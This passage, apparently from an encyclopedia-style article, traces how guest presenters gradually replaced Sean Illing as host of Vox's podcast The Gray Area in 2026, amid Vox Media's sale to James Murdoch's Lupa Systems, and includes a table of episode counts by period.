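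In late July he discussed religion with Elizabeth Bruenig, whom Vox had announced as a guest at the 2021 relaunch. In the episode, "A skeptic considers the case for God", they talked about Dostoevsky, the limits of science, whether people can choose to believe, and whether living with uncertainty is a form of faith.

### New owner, other presenters

On 20 May 2026, Jim Bankoff, the head of Vox's parent company, Vox Media, explained on Recode's *Channels with Peter Kafka* why he was selling a large part of the company to James Murdoch, the media investor and son of Rupert Murdoch. Kafka's podcast was part of the network Bankoff was selling. Murdoch's company, Lupa Systems, reportedly completed its purchase of Vox and the podcast network on 8 July.

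Illing hosted most new episodes of *The Gray Area* that spring. Guest hosts replaced him twice, both times before Bankoff's interview: Zack Beauchamp, a Vox correspondent, on 17 April, and Miles Bryan, a Vox reporter and producer, on 15 May. Guest hosts appeared more often over the summer and had replaced him entirely by the autumn. The table counts the episodes listed for each period. "Other presenters" includes episodes borrowed from other Vox podcasts.

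| Period in 2026 | Episodes listed | New, with Illing | Repeats with Illing | Other presenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February to 1 June | 28 | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| June to about 21 August | 17 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 28 September to 23 November | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The latest new episode Illing is known to have hosted dates from about mid-August. He talked with the writer and philosopher Ian Bogost about the small physical pleasures, such as driving a stick shift, that people have given up for convenience. He may have hosted other episodes between late August and 27 September.

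From 28 September to 12 October, the presenters were Christine Emba, Sally Herships and Bryan, along with Sally Helm in an episode borrowed from the science podcast *Unexplainable*. Emba, a columnist and author, had been Illing's guest in May, when they discussed young people's retreat from dating and sex. Herships directs the audio programme at Columbia University's journalism school. Jonquilyn Hill, who hosts Vox's *Explain It to Me*, had stood in once that summer and joined the rotation in late October. Bryan presented five of the sixteen autumn episodes, more than anyone else, and Hill presented four.

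The show still covered much of its usual range of subjects without Illing. Between 16 October and 23 November, Vox released episodes on prediction markets, the declining quality of chocolate and the race to build artificial superintelligence. Herships returned on 23 November to interview the journalist Michael Scott Moore about forgiving the Somali pirates who held him hostage for 977 days.

No explanation for Illing's absence appears in the notes to these episodes, and none has come to light elsewhere from him or Vox, though he may have given one on social media or on air. His name was still in the show's title on 12 October. On 23 November Vox still called Herships a "guest host", which normally implies a regular host, but it used the term loosely that autumn and sometimes described Bryan and Hill simply as hosts.
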